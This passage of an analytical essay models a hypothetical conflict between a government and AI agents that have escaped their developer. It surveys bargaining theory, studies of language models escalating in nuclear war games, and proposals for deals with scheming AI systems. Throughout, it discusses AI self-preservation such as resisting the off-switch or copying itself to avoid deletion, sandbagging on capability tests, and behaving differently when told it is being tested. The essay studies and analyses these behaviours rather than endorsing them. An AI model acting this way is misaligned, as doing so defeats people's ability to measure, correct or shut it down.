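In the repeated version of the limited-war game, each side got 0.4 a round from mutual restraint and 0.1 from total war, and a side that betrayed the other got 0.5. Restraint lasted if each side valued the next round at least a quarter as much as the present one. That minimum rises as the agents' payoff from total war increases, even if their other payoffs stay the same.

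| Agents' payoff from total war | Least they must value the next round |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 |
| 0.39 | 0.91 |
| 0.4 or more | No value is enough |

At 0.4, the agents get as much from total war as from restraint, so retaliation no longer leaves them worse off and no amount of patience will sustain the limit. If both sides can foresee when that will happen, the limit has a known end date and, like the one-year permit described earlier, may fail well before it.

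A better chance of winning would not by itself bring the agents to that point. If total war still destroyed four fifths of the prize, even certain victory would be worth only 0.2. The agents would also have to lose less in the war. With a 0.8 chance of winning and half the prize surviving, total war would be worth 0.4 to them. So a government worried about whether the limit will last should watch both how strong the agents are and how well they could do without the power stations, networks and people that a total war would destroy.

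The humans could also try to keep the limit by offering the agents more for respecting it. The two sides can adjust shares of money and computing capacity a little each year as the balance of power changes, but they cannot adjust a threshold this way. "No deaths" holds partly because it is absolute, and "few deaths" would lack that advantage. If a limit is to survive a power shift, the two sides probably have to adjust what each receives for keeping it.

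### Aims that cannot be split

Fearon argued that the parties to a dispute can nearly always find a way to divide what looks indivisible, for example by drawing lots. Powell agrees that such bargains exist, so he treats indivisible issues as commitment problems. Suppose the agents have a 0.3 chance of winning a war against the government, and the two sides instead draw lots over whether the agents may keep running, with a 30 percent chance that the agents win the draw. Both sides do better on average than they would by fighting, since the agents expect 0.3 instead of 0.24 and the government 0.7 instead of 0.56. But agents who lost the draw would still have a 0.3 chance of winning a war and would gain nothing by accepting the result.

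Some aims are harder to divide because gaining part of them also makes a side stronger. Goldstein's example from human war is the Golan Heights, the high ground that Israel took from Syria in 1967. Whoever holds it has a military advantage, so any division changes what each side can demand next. Powell adds the example of Czechoslovakia, which gave up the border region containing its main fortifications in the Munich crisis of 1938. Less than six months later, Germany occupied Prague.

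Goldstein expects two disputes with AI systems to be of this kind:

- The off-switch. People want to be able to turn a powerful AI system off, and almost any goal gives the system a reason to resist. At even odds, agents who accepted a reliable off-switch would see their chance of winning a war fall from 0.5 to nearly nothing. That is about twice the shift that a patient side can accept when war destroys a fifth of the prize.
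- Self-improvement. Better abilities help with almost any goal, so AI systems would probably want the right to improve themselves. Permission for a little improvement gives them a little more power, which they could use to demand more.

The settlement imagined earlier, in which the agents keep running with a fixed amount of capacity under inspection, has the same weakness. Inspectors would learn where the agents' sites are, and the government could use that knowledge to seize the sites. Rebels who hand in their weapons under a peace deal take a similar risk.

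Some concessions shift power less. A promise to store the agents' weights might matter a great deal to them but would add little to their strength, at least while the government held the only copy. The two sides would find it easier to trade valuable things that are hard to turn into power, which rules out money and computing capacity.

### When the AI no longer needs people

In the bargaining model, power is the chance of winning. Mohseni studies a different kind of shift, in which people lose their leverage over an AI whether or not anyone fights, and he measures that leverage with two quantities.

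The AI's independence is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without people, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The harm humans can do to the AI is the output it would lose if bargaining broke down, divided by the most it could produce with all resources.

An AI that doesn't care about people will give them resources only to keep their help or to avoid the cost they can impose. It will therefore give up a share of at most (1 − independence) + cost. Mohseni compares this with the share people need to be as well off as before AI existed. If AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, people need a quarter of the resources.

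| AI's independence | Cost humans can impose | Most the AI would give | Enough for people to keep their pre-AI standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.55 | Possibly |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.15 | No |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | No |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Possibly |

When the AI is fully independent, people can stay as well off as before only if they can do damage worth more than 25% of what the AI can produce. This condition is demanding because the damage required rises as the AI grows. If people can destroy 30 units of output, they meet the condition when the AI can produce 100 units, but not when it can produce 1,000, because 30 units is then only 3% of its output.

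Mohseni assumes, but does not derive from his model, that independence will rise and the relative cost will fall as AI becomes more capable. I think whether the second assumption holds depends on the weapon. A bomb destroys a fixed number of machines, so it matters less as the machines multiply. A flaw shared by every copy of a model could stop the same fraction of copies however many there were. Agents would have a strong reason to find and fix such a flaw, though, and the government could not show that it knew of one without revealing it.

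"Possibly" is the right word in the table because an AI will give people less than the most it would be willing to give. Mohseni imagines an AI that becomes steadily more independent, better at bargaining and more dangerous to fight, with resources three times as productive as before. People could in principle keep their old standard until the AI could do two thirds of its work without them, but they fall below it when the AI can do only about a third, because it bargains harder.

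### Peace without a good outcome

These results concern peaceful agreements, which only have to be better for people than no deal. If a breakdown would leave people with 40 percent of their former standard of living, they would gain by accepting any peace that left them with more than that. Mohseni draws a comparison with US horses and mules, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

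A conflict that ends this way is contained by any definition of limited war. Containment keeps people from losing everything in a war, but as their leverage shrinks, we can infer less about what they keep from the fact that a conflict was contained.

People who expect a bad bargain later may decide to stop AI development while they still can. Mohseni shows that they may do so even if both sides would gain from continuing, because the AI can't commit to sharing the gains. This is the same problem that leads to preventive war, except that people halt development instead of attacking.

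Improving an AI's alignment does not necessarily make people less likely to halt its development. In one of Mohseni's numerical examples, alignment is the weight that the AI puts on people's welfare instead of its own goal. He varies the AI's later independence and bargaining power, and finds that people halt development wastefully in 65 percent of cases if alignment is zero. The figure rises to 86 percent at 0.8 and falls to zero only when alignment is just above 0.995. A fairly well-aligned AI gives people a very good deal while it is weak, which makes the later deal look worse. The percentages depend on the numbers Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

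To halt in time, people also have to know how capable the AI is. Suppose they would stop any AI that they knew to be highly capable, that continuing is worth 100 to the AI, and that tests catch 60 percent of attempts to hide ability. Hiding then has an expected value of 40, so the AI gains by hiding if the drawbacks amount to less than that. Mohseni finds that aligned and misaligned systems would both hide under these conditions, as long as highly capable systems are not too common. A government that caught an AI underperforming on purpose would therefore learn that it was capable, but not that it was hostile.

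### Could people live with the shift?

Goldstein cites a 1996 paper by Fearon for the view that rational opponents may still be able to avoid war by bargaining if power shifts continuously. Fearon's model covers disputes over sources of strength, such as territory, where the weaker side can concede a little at a time at a pace it controls.

The argument is less reassuring if the agents grow stronger without any concession. Suppose their chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.8 over ten rounds instead of one. The humans could have up to the whole prize in each of those rounds, but only 0.36 of it in each round afterwards. Preventive war becomes the better choice once there are 23 later rounds, compared with three in the original example. A gradual shift therefore delays the point at which war becomes the better choice, but whether it prevents war depends on how much the humans value later rounds.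 If they value each round at 95 percent of the one before, a rise that takes eight rounds or more gives them no reason to attack.

Doubt about the shift in power also helps limits last. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a rivalry between states in which the United States might gain overwhelming power from AI, and its adversaries might attack first to prevent it. The adversaries may not be certain that such power is possible, that the United States will get it, or that it would use it against them. In the human-AI example, the humans can keep up to 0.76 a round if the jump never comes. With that much to keep over a long series of rounds, they should attack only if they think the jump is more likely than not. If the two sides split the savings from peace evenly, that threshold falls to one in four.

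Patell and Guest also ask how the rising side could make a promise of restraint believable. The promise would need to carry a penalty larger than the gain from breaking it later. If the agents promised to leave the humans 0.56 a round after the jump, they would keep 0.44 and could get 0.64 by fighting, so the penalty would have to be at least 0.2 a round. A fine that seems huge to the agents today might be trivial after the jump. A promise made in good faith can also fail if the promiser's aims change, which is a particular worry with AI agents because people or other AI systems may retrain them.

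Goldstein mainly proposes capping the growth itself, by slowing the increase in AI capabilities and limiting how far AI systems may improve other AI systems. The cap need not stop all growth. In the example, if the agents' chance of winning could never rise above 0.55, the humans would have no reason to start a preventive war, however quickly it reached that level. But capping agents that have escaped their developer means limiting their self-improvement, which is one of the hardest disputes to settle. The government might still enforce the cap indirectly by restricting the agents' access to chips and electricity. It would need reliable measurements, which the agents would have a reason to spoil.

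Several AI systems might also balance one another. Prussia stopped short of crushing Austria in 1866 partly because France might have intervened, and an AI weakened by fighting people could likewise be vulnerable to a rival AI. Goldstein suggests building AI systems that think in very different ways, so that they would struggle to unite against people. He borrows Schelling's image of a man with six bullets who can hold off a mob of twenty if its members cannot act together. But the same divisions may also prevent the AI systems from keeping a settlement.

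Competition would help people less in peacetime bargaining. Mohseni finds that if several AI systems bid for people's cooperation, the human share can rise to the value of what people contribute, but no higher. That limit falls towards zero as the AI systems become independent of people, however many are bidding. Copies of one model might not bid against each other at all.

The preventive-war example assumes that the agents will take whatever their strength allows, and Matthew Barnett disputes a version of that assumption. According to Mohseni, Barnett argued in 2024 that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Satisfying people takes few resources, and an AI with limited wants could leave them alone. If the agents wanted only 0.3 of the prize, the humans could keep 0.7 a round after the jump, which is better than the 0.56 they would get from war.

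Mohseni accepts this for an AI that can get what it wants without taking anything people have. But an AI with open-ended goals would want more land, energy and materials, and it could outbid people for them without attacking anyone. Humans would also have to be convinced that an AI's wants were limited, since an AI with unlimited wants would claim they were limited until it was strong.

He adds that people may want to be able to correct the AI as well as live comfortably. If so, goods that the AI can easily supply will not satisfy them, and the AI has to care about them enough to accept correction. More effective correction interferes more with the AI's own goal, so the AI would have to care more to accept it. The dispute then returns to the off-switch, which an AI with modest wants might still refuse to give up.

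## How do today's language models behave in escalation games?

Goldstein, Powell and Mohseni reason about what a player with certain aims and strengths would do. Researchers can also put existing language models in charge of imaginary countries and record how far they escalate. These models are not self-directed agents like those in the imagined conflict, but such agents would probably run on similar models.

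The most detailed games of this kind are in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play out 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself.

### How the games worked

The two sides were nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more warheads and a cautious young president, while the other had a larger army and an unpredictable premier. On each of the 329 turns, both sides moved at the same time. A model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement.

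The 30 possible actions, adapted from Kahn's ladder, were eight concessions, a return to the starting line, eleven kinds of diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure, and ten nuclear steps. The nuclear steps ranged from announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" to attacking the enemy's capital and cities. The models received descriptions of the steps but no numbers.

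Payne added accidents to the game. Whenever a side chose a nuclear step, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of raising that choice by one to three steps. Only that side knew the increase was accidental.

Territory decided the winner, and each turn it shifted towards the side that had escalated further. A lead of five points ended the game. Nine games could last up to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won.

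### Seeing the line and crossing it

All three models treated the first use of a nuclear weapon as fundamentally different from conventional fighting, at least in their written reasoning. Claude, for example, explained one move as a way to shock its opponent "before nuclear thresholds are crossed." The table shows how often each model reached a given level in its 14 games.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
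|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat against cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side crossed the line of tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games. That count slightly overstates nuclear use, because two of the steps above the line are only threats. On three occasions a model made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

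Moves above the line were also rarer than one would infer from the count of games, making up between 4 and 11 percent of the models' 658 moves. In 28 moves, a model chose tactical use or higher and the game continued. Any others came on the last turn of a game, and there were at most 42 last-turn moves across all games.

Even so, a side that recognises a threshold may still be tempted to cross it, because such a conspicuous step is a good way to show resolve. In one game, Claude described limited nuclear use as a way to show that it would not passively accept conventional defeat.

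The models did seem to have a limit, but it was above the first use of nuclear weapons. Claude often threatened cities and never attacked them. Payne concludes that the models put their main firebreak between tactical use and total annihilation, whereas since 1945 people have put it at any nuclear use. This is another case of mismatched landmarks. If a government expected AI agents to stop at the first nuclear weapon and the agents expected to stop at the first city, each could think it was keeping to the limit.

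GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, but it reached it twice because the game's accident rule escalated its chosen move. Once it had chosen a final warning, one step below all-out war, and once an expanded campaign of tactical strikes, three steps below. Choosing the final warning carried a 5 to 15 percent chance of total war. At 15 percent, choosing it three turns in a row would carry a risk of about 39 percent. Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" works the same way, so making one can lead to a war that nobody chose.

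Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately. It did so on the fourth turn of a scenario in which it was told that the enemy was about to strike and that hesitating meant annihilation.

### Why nobody conceded

In 658 moves, no model chose any of the eight concessions, even a symbolic one. The mildest move they made was to return all forces to the starting line, which happened 45 times. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give way, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

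I think the game's rules explain much of this behavior. A side lost territory if it conceded while its opponent kept pressing. The two sides could not settle except by surrender, so a model that proposed a ceasefire gave up ground for an offer its opponent could not accept. When Khrushchev withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962, he got an American promise not to invade the island and a private assurance about American missiles in Turkey. A leader in this game could make a similar withdrawal but could not negotiate anything in return.

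The rules mattered even more in another set of games between language models. *Age of LLM* (2026) reports 46 matches that ended in a nuclear launch and 8 that ended some other way. Only the winner ever launched. The rules kept launches secret, so the loser had to decide whether to fire back without knowing that missiles were on the way. The pattern therefore doesn't necessarily show a failure of deterrence, and the paper calls it largely mechanical. It does find one sign of restraint, since no losing model fired just in case.

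Payne also reports that nuclear threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level moves, most of which were signals rather than strikes. After tactical nuclear use or higher, the rate was 18 percent in his main text and 14 percent (4 of 28) in an appendix. The models also made 285 explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"), and opponents de-escalated after 27 percent of them.

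These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated after ordinary conventional moves. If that happened 10 percent of the time, the threats had some effect, but if it happened 25 percent of the time, they probably had none. The counts also miss successful deterrence, where a model decided not to escalate in the first place.

The models' handling of accidents is more worrying, because the rules explain less of it. There were 46 accidents across 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts suggested considering it. Some models planned to benefit from looking reckless, but their opponents took the accidents as evidence of character. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had a "consistent escalation bias," a less forgiving response than the German command's when Polish troops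 used gas in 1939.

### What a deadline did to GPT-5.2

GPT-5.2 crossed the line of tactical use in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. It lost all four open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight with a deadline. In the open-ended games, its opponents pushed harder once they learned that it would hold back.

In one contest over mineral rights, GPT-5.2 was behind on the fifteenth and last turn. It reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover," used a nuclear weapon and won. In another game, it spent 18 turns announcing stronger actions than it took. Gemini dismissed its warnings as bluffs, and on turn 19 of 20 GPT-5.2 launched tactical strikes, which the accident rule turned into all-out war.

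This fits the earlier point that a fixed end date undermines restraint, but the deadline may not have been the only cause. As Payne acknowledges, each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, and those scenarios often raised the stakes too. In one of them, defeat meant prison or execution for the country's leaders, and the instructions said that "all options must be considered" despite the nuclear taboo. The average level of Claude's and Gemini's moves barely changed between the two kinds of game, so this is evidence about GPT-5.2 rather than language models in general.

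GPT-5.2's game against itself came closest to a limited war of any in the tournament. It ran for all 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, although one was slowly losing territory. Claude's game against itself, in a different scenario, escalated to nuclear weapons by turn 4 and was over by turn 7. Copies of one model can apparently either restrain each other or escalate quickly, but one game each is very little evidence.

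### When escalation brings no points

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) tested models without an opponent or a score. Experts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. Varying the country and the wording produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models from American and Chinese companies, including GPT-5.2, answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

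In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a nuclear-armed state to take one of five actions: not escalate, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for Zhipu's GLM, and nearly all of these were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose not to escalate in 58 percent of its answers.

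That looks far more restrained than the tournament, but a low rate per decision can still mean a large risk over a whole game. The tournament games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 to 32 decisions across both sides. If each of 31 decisions carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use would be 47 percent. At 1 percent it would be 27 percent. Real risks would be less evenly spread, since most decisions in a crisis are probably safe and a few are very dangerous.

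The models also gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, with rates ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. For 24 percent of prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models but also chose nuclear use most often, so more consistent models were not always safer.

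The effect of this instability on a group of AI agents depends on how the group decides. If five copies voted, the majority would outvote an unusually aggressive one, but if each could act alone, the most aggressive copy would set the level of the conflict. The benchmark suggests that in about a quarter of crises, some copies would choose a nuclear threat or strike and others would not.

Which country the models advised made a large difference. On average, they chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that the gap need not be bias, because states have different nuclear policies. Adding sentences that called the threat existential and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike had a smaller effect, at most about 8 percentage points, with an increase of 4 points for GPT-5.2.

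### When nobody can hit back

Deterrence and decency can both produce restraint, and most games don't separate the two. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) separated them by removing deterrence. The model advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a board game against a country without nuclear weapons. A launch would win immediately, and retaliation was impossible. The prompt told the model that its leaders expected it to win and never mentioned civilians or ethics.

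Touchent varied how much the country needed to launch by describing it as losing badly, level, or so far ahead that it would win anyway. The table shows how often some of the nine models launched when prompted in English. Each figure is based on 30 runs.

| Model | Losing | Level | Winning anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
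| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 was passive in the open-ended crises, but it destroyed a defenceless opponent every time, even when it had already won. Claude Opus 4.6 did so only to avoid defeat. Since the opponent could not retaliate, Opus's restraint in the other two cases must have come from the model itself. Governments would find such restraint valuable because it doesn't depend on a threat.

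Restraint can be fragile, though. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the runs in which it was winning anyway. When Touchent told it to do all its analysis in English, the rate rose to 93 percent. When he kept the prompt in English but told it to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 percent. He suggests that Japanese carries more of the memory of nuclear bombing. Whatever the reason, a government that had tested a model in one language could be badly wrong about how it would behave in another.

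### Earlier studies and newer models

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, in which language models played invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine*, a study from the same year by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive.

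Those studies used models such as GPT-4, which OpenAI has replaced several times since. Later researchers have added real countries, many repeated runs, and longer games in which players remember each other's behaviour. Their work supports the early finding that escalation is unpredictable, but not the idea that language models are simply aggressive, since the same model can appear pacifist in one game and launch every time in another.

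Nobody appears to have repeated Payne's tournament with newer models. The best recent evidence comes from a simpler test in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026). Chupilkin asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to play a national leader and rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. The average rating was 20.7. When he added one sentence saying they were being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3 and every model's rating dropped. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

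The extra sentence also changed what the ratings depended on. Without it, the chance of winning mattered most for 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian deaths mattered most for 12 of them, chiefly because the chance of winning mattered less. A model that seems peaceful in a safety test may be less so when nothing reminds it of one, though Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone. A test could also make a model look too aggressive, since the model may launch more readily when it treats a crisis as a board game than when it treats the deaths as real.

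### How people play

None of the recent studies described here gave people the same problems as the models. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which tests eight models in a dispute over Greenland, describes a matched human comparison as the strongest next step.

Older games suggest that people are more cautious than language models. In 1961 Schelling helped run games about a Berlin crisis for American officials, and the organisers had trouble getting the players to start a fight at all. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, the political scientist Reid Pauly (2018) examined the records of 26 American war games and found that the officials and experts who played them were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against enemies that had none.

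But those players sat in teams, argued with colleagues and had careers to think about, and no program gave them territory for escalating. The format of a game may matter as much as who plays it. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, cites a 2021 study which found that war games with heavy computer automation more often led to nuclear use. A fair comparison would have people play under the tournament's rules, including its deadlines. I would expect them to use nuclear weapons less than the models did, but more than Pauly's officials did.

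### From the game to the imagined conflict

Panda and Reddie (2026) object in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between language models are evidence about language models and not about human wars. That is a good reason not to use the games to predict what presidents will do, but it is less of a problem here, where the question is what AI systems will do.

One plausible explanation for the escalation is that models learn strategy from published writing, which covers threats and resolve far more than ending a war or living with defeat. States also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. AI agents in a real conflict might have the same bias from their training.

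Other features of the games apply less well to human-AI conflict. The prompts told the models to play human leaders and gave them a personality and a country, and the benchmark shows how much changing the country can matter. Agents acting to keep themselves running would have no assigned role, though they might adopt one from fiction about machines at war with humanity. They would also face people, who might be easier or harder to provoke than another model.

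The largest difference is what the players stood to lose. In the tournament, nuclear fighting wore down both armies, but cities and people did not count towards victory, and players faced no consequences after the last turn. Limited war theory would predict a lot of escalation under those rules, whoever was playing. The agents in the imagined conflict would have more reason to stop, but none of these games tests whether a model would stop for that reason.

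The results could still influence a conflict by changing what people expect. A minister might read that language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. The minister might then put the chance that the agents would hold back well below the even odds that the limited-war game requires, and decide to strike first. The agents could have read the same reports and could expect that the minister had too.

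## Could humans set up limits before a conflict starts?

Past enemies mostly found their limits in things that already existed, such as a river or a shared dislike of poison gas. AI developers could try to create limits before a conflict, while they are still designing the AI systems. Restraint between human enemies depended on both sides recognising the limits, being able to see breaches, expecting to deal with each other again, and still having something to lose. Each proposal is meant to supply at least one of these conditions.

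### Counterparts made on purpose

Goldstein thinks humans and AI systems lack focal points because they have so little in common, so he proposes making them more alike. Developers could build AI systems that resemble people in structure, perhaps with physical or partly biological bodies. A ban on biological weapons might then protect both sides. In the imagined conflict, if each agent depended on a single machine, it would have something like a life to lose, and the government could spare the machines in return for the safety of hospital patients.

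But an agent may fight to keep anything it could lose. Saklakov's AI went to war because it valued continued operation, and an AI indifferent to shutdown would have had no such motive. A developer who could choose would do better to build a system that accepts shutdown. Counterparts make sense only for systems that will try to preserve themselves anyway.

Goldstein also favours a clear line between civilian and military AI systems, which would supply a recognisable limit and give the agents something to lose. The government could license programs such as hospital schedulers, run them on separate machines, and promise not to retaliate against them unless the agents used them to attack. Separate machines would help because inspectors can check a building more easily than the purpose of software. But the agents could hide inside a licensed program without visibly changing it, and if the government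 found them in one, it would suspect all the others. The agents might also not care what happened to the licensed programs.

Goldstein's third idea comes from Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction. In 1955 Szilard suggested "price lists" that match each loss with an equivalent one. Goldstein imagines pairing each human city with a cluster of computers. A smaller list for the imagined conflict might look like this.

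| If the agents | The government would |
|---|---|
| Interrupt the developer's services for a day | Suspend one of their sites for a day |
| Destroy a company's records | Destroy equipment of similar value |
| Disable a hospital for a day | Close one site permanently |

A list of proportionate responses, known to both sides in advance, would make reprisals easier to recognise and keep misjudged replies from escalating.

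However, a reprisal that takes away only as much as the agents gained deters them only if it is certain to follow. With reprisals as unreliable as in the earlier example, the government would have to threaten losses more than twice as large as the agents' gain from an act, and the agents might then see the list as a plan for escalation.

Setting a price can also make a forbidden act look like something for sale. In a study by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, day-care centres in Haifa began fining parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late. A ban on attacking hospitals is a clearer limit than a price for attacking them, so a price list probably suits only losses that both sides could tolerate.

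### A territory for AI systems

Goldstein thinks geography may be the greatest obstacle to shared limits. He suggests that people voluntarily create a physical state for AI systems in a place such as Antarctica, so that any war could centre on its borders. In the imagined conflict, the agents would move to an isolated complex, and the rule could be as simple as Schelling's river, with agents staying inside and soldiers staying outside.

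Soldiers crossing that border would be easy to see, but software could cross it unnoticed. The government would have to inspect everything the agents sent out or cut their connection, which would remove most of their chances to trade.

The complex could also tempt either side to attack. The government would have all the agents in one place, and agents that could supply themselves would no longer need the networks they might attack. The safest arrangement would probably be a site that could survive a surprise attack and run for some months on stored fuel, but would then need imported parts. This arrangement would last only until the agents learned to make the parts themselves.

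Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems political and legal rights in existing countries, so that they identify with those countries instead of with an AI government. Another option is a democratic AI state, since many scholars think democracies almost never fight each other. Agents with a vote could oppose a shutdown law without attacking anyone, and would have a reason to keep dealing with the people who share their institutions. But software that can copy itself could multiply its votes. The evidence about democracies also may not apply to AI systems, because it comes from human states, whose citizens have lives and property to lose in a war.

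### Contracts, property and courts

Tacit limits require each side to guess what the other means. AI systems and people can also talk, and several recent proposals would let them make agreements that a court could enforce. In the repeated-trade model, trade gives each side a reason to preserve the other.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents hold assets through legal entities called A-corps. If the agents in the imagined conflict had formed one, the government would know whom to sue after a breach and which accounts to freeze. The money could, however, help a system that behaves well only until it is strong enough not to. *How to Count AIs* replies that such systems would seek resources anyway, in less visible ways, whereas the law can monitor an A-corp, confiscate its assets and dissolve it. That answer covers only the wealth the agents keep inside the A-corp, and agents planning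 a betrayal would move some of it out first.

*Against Coercion* (2026) would give AI systems irrevocable rights to own their weights and the computing resources they need to exist. It predicts that several superintelligent systems will exist in different jurisdictions, and argues that none would try to dominate if its continued existence were secure. These rights may reassure AI systems, but they conflict with the proposal to penalize AI systems by seizing their property.

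*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) responds to experts who fear that AI rights would outlaw the off-switch. It proposes balancing AI rights against human rights through due process, as courts do when human rights conflict. It concedes that systems without rights may be easier to turn off, but argues that advanced systems may cooperate less if people can delete them at will.

Due process takes time, and agents facing shutdown could use that time to copy themselves. A workable version might let the government suspend the agents at once but require a hearing before deleting them. Suspension is reversible if the government keeps the weights, so the agents would have less reason to resist it by force.

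Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that basic private law rights are "not a panacea" and that the law may also need to impose duties directly on AI systems. They think the rights have to come first, because an AI without property cannot pay damages and an AI without legal standing has little reason to appear in court.

### Offers to systems that reveal themselves

An AI system that secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate is called a schemer. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, from an AI safety organisation in California, proposes paying such systems to reveal themselves before a conflict begins. The plan has several steps:

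- The developer offers to donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests.
- In return, the AI demonstrates its misalignment, stops sabotaging safety work, and reports security flaws and any secret signals its copies use.
- The foundation releases some of the money when the developer can check the AI's help, and invests the rest.
- Later investigators with better tools judge whether the AI kept its word. The AI can then direct spending on anything that is not harmful.

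Redwood Research has in mind AI systems with less than about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. These systems can expect stronger successors to replace them. They could secretly help a successor take power, but it might not share their goals, and the two could not agree on terms in advance. Humans have an advantage over a successor because they already exist and can negotiate.

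Suppose the AI values complete control at 100 and has a 1 percent chance of getting it. Its present course is then worth 1. An offer worth 5 is better if the AI sees more than a 20 percent chance that people will honor it. An offer worth 50 needs only a little more than a 2 percent chance, but a very generous offer may be harder to believe. The AI would also have to count what it would lose by confessing. Peter Salib, quoted in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, warns that an AI that reveals itself may lead its developer to change it or withdraw it from use, so confessing may be a bad deal even if the developer honors the offer.

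*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* mentions a sanctuary for AI systems that have already escaped, as those in the imagined conflict have, and would rather retire on an allowance than try to take over. The allowance would give them a reason to keep dealing with people and something to lose.

*A taxonomy of barriers* also explains why many deals may fail even between honest parties. A company cannot promise resources that belong to the public or to future generations, and a government might object to private negotiations with a dangerous system. An AI's abilities might improve so fast that it went almost directly from being too well controlled to need payment to being so strong that it would reject any offer its developer could make. If the AI's goals were abhorrent, paying it might be worse than accepting the risk from a later system with better goals. The essay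 puts the chance of a large, clearly recognisable range of acceptable deals at under 80 percent.

### Could an AI believe the offer?

An AI has good reasons to doubt human promises. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) points out that developers routinely place models in invented situations, that a stranger can pretend to be the developer, and that no law protects an AI from fraud. The developer has also selected, directly or indirectly, everything the AI has seen. A model offered generous terms for confessing may reasonably conclude that it is being tested.

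Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* suggests that developers should not deceive AI systems about deals, should adopt a special marker that guarantees that any statement it accompanies is true, and should compensate AI systems that suffer harm by helping people. Forethought turns these suggestions into a draft company policy. Only designated staff could use the marker, and the company would filter it out of messages from users. An officer would review every use and publish a quarterly report. The company would also include its internal discussions of the policy in the model's training data, without removing evidence of violations, so that the model could learn how well the company had kept its word.

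The policy against false offers would prevent researchers from using them to find out how a model behaves when someone offers it a deal. Forethought would still allow some deceptive tests, but with restrictions that make the real offers easier to recognise.

It would also do less for the imagined conflict, because filtering protects a model only if the developer controls the messages it receives. Anyone could send the escaped agents a copy of the marker. A cryptographic signature would be better, since it lets the recipient confirm who sent a message. *Being honest with AIs* identifies no way for a language model to check a signature without outside tools. A developer could tamper with those tools, but agents running their own machines could check the signature themselves. They would then know that the government had made the promise, but not whether it would keep it.

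There is little evidence about how models respond to real offers. According to Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish tested whether Claude 3 Opus would stop lying to experimenters if it could object to tasks it disliked. Some versions of the test added a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of the model's choice. Claude accepted the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers paid. At least for this 2024 model, though, the money had no more effect than a chance to take its objection directly to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare.

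### Could people check the AI's side?

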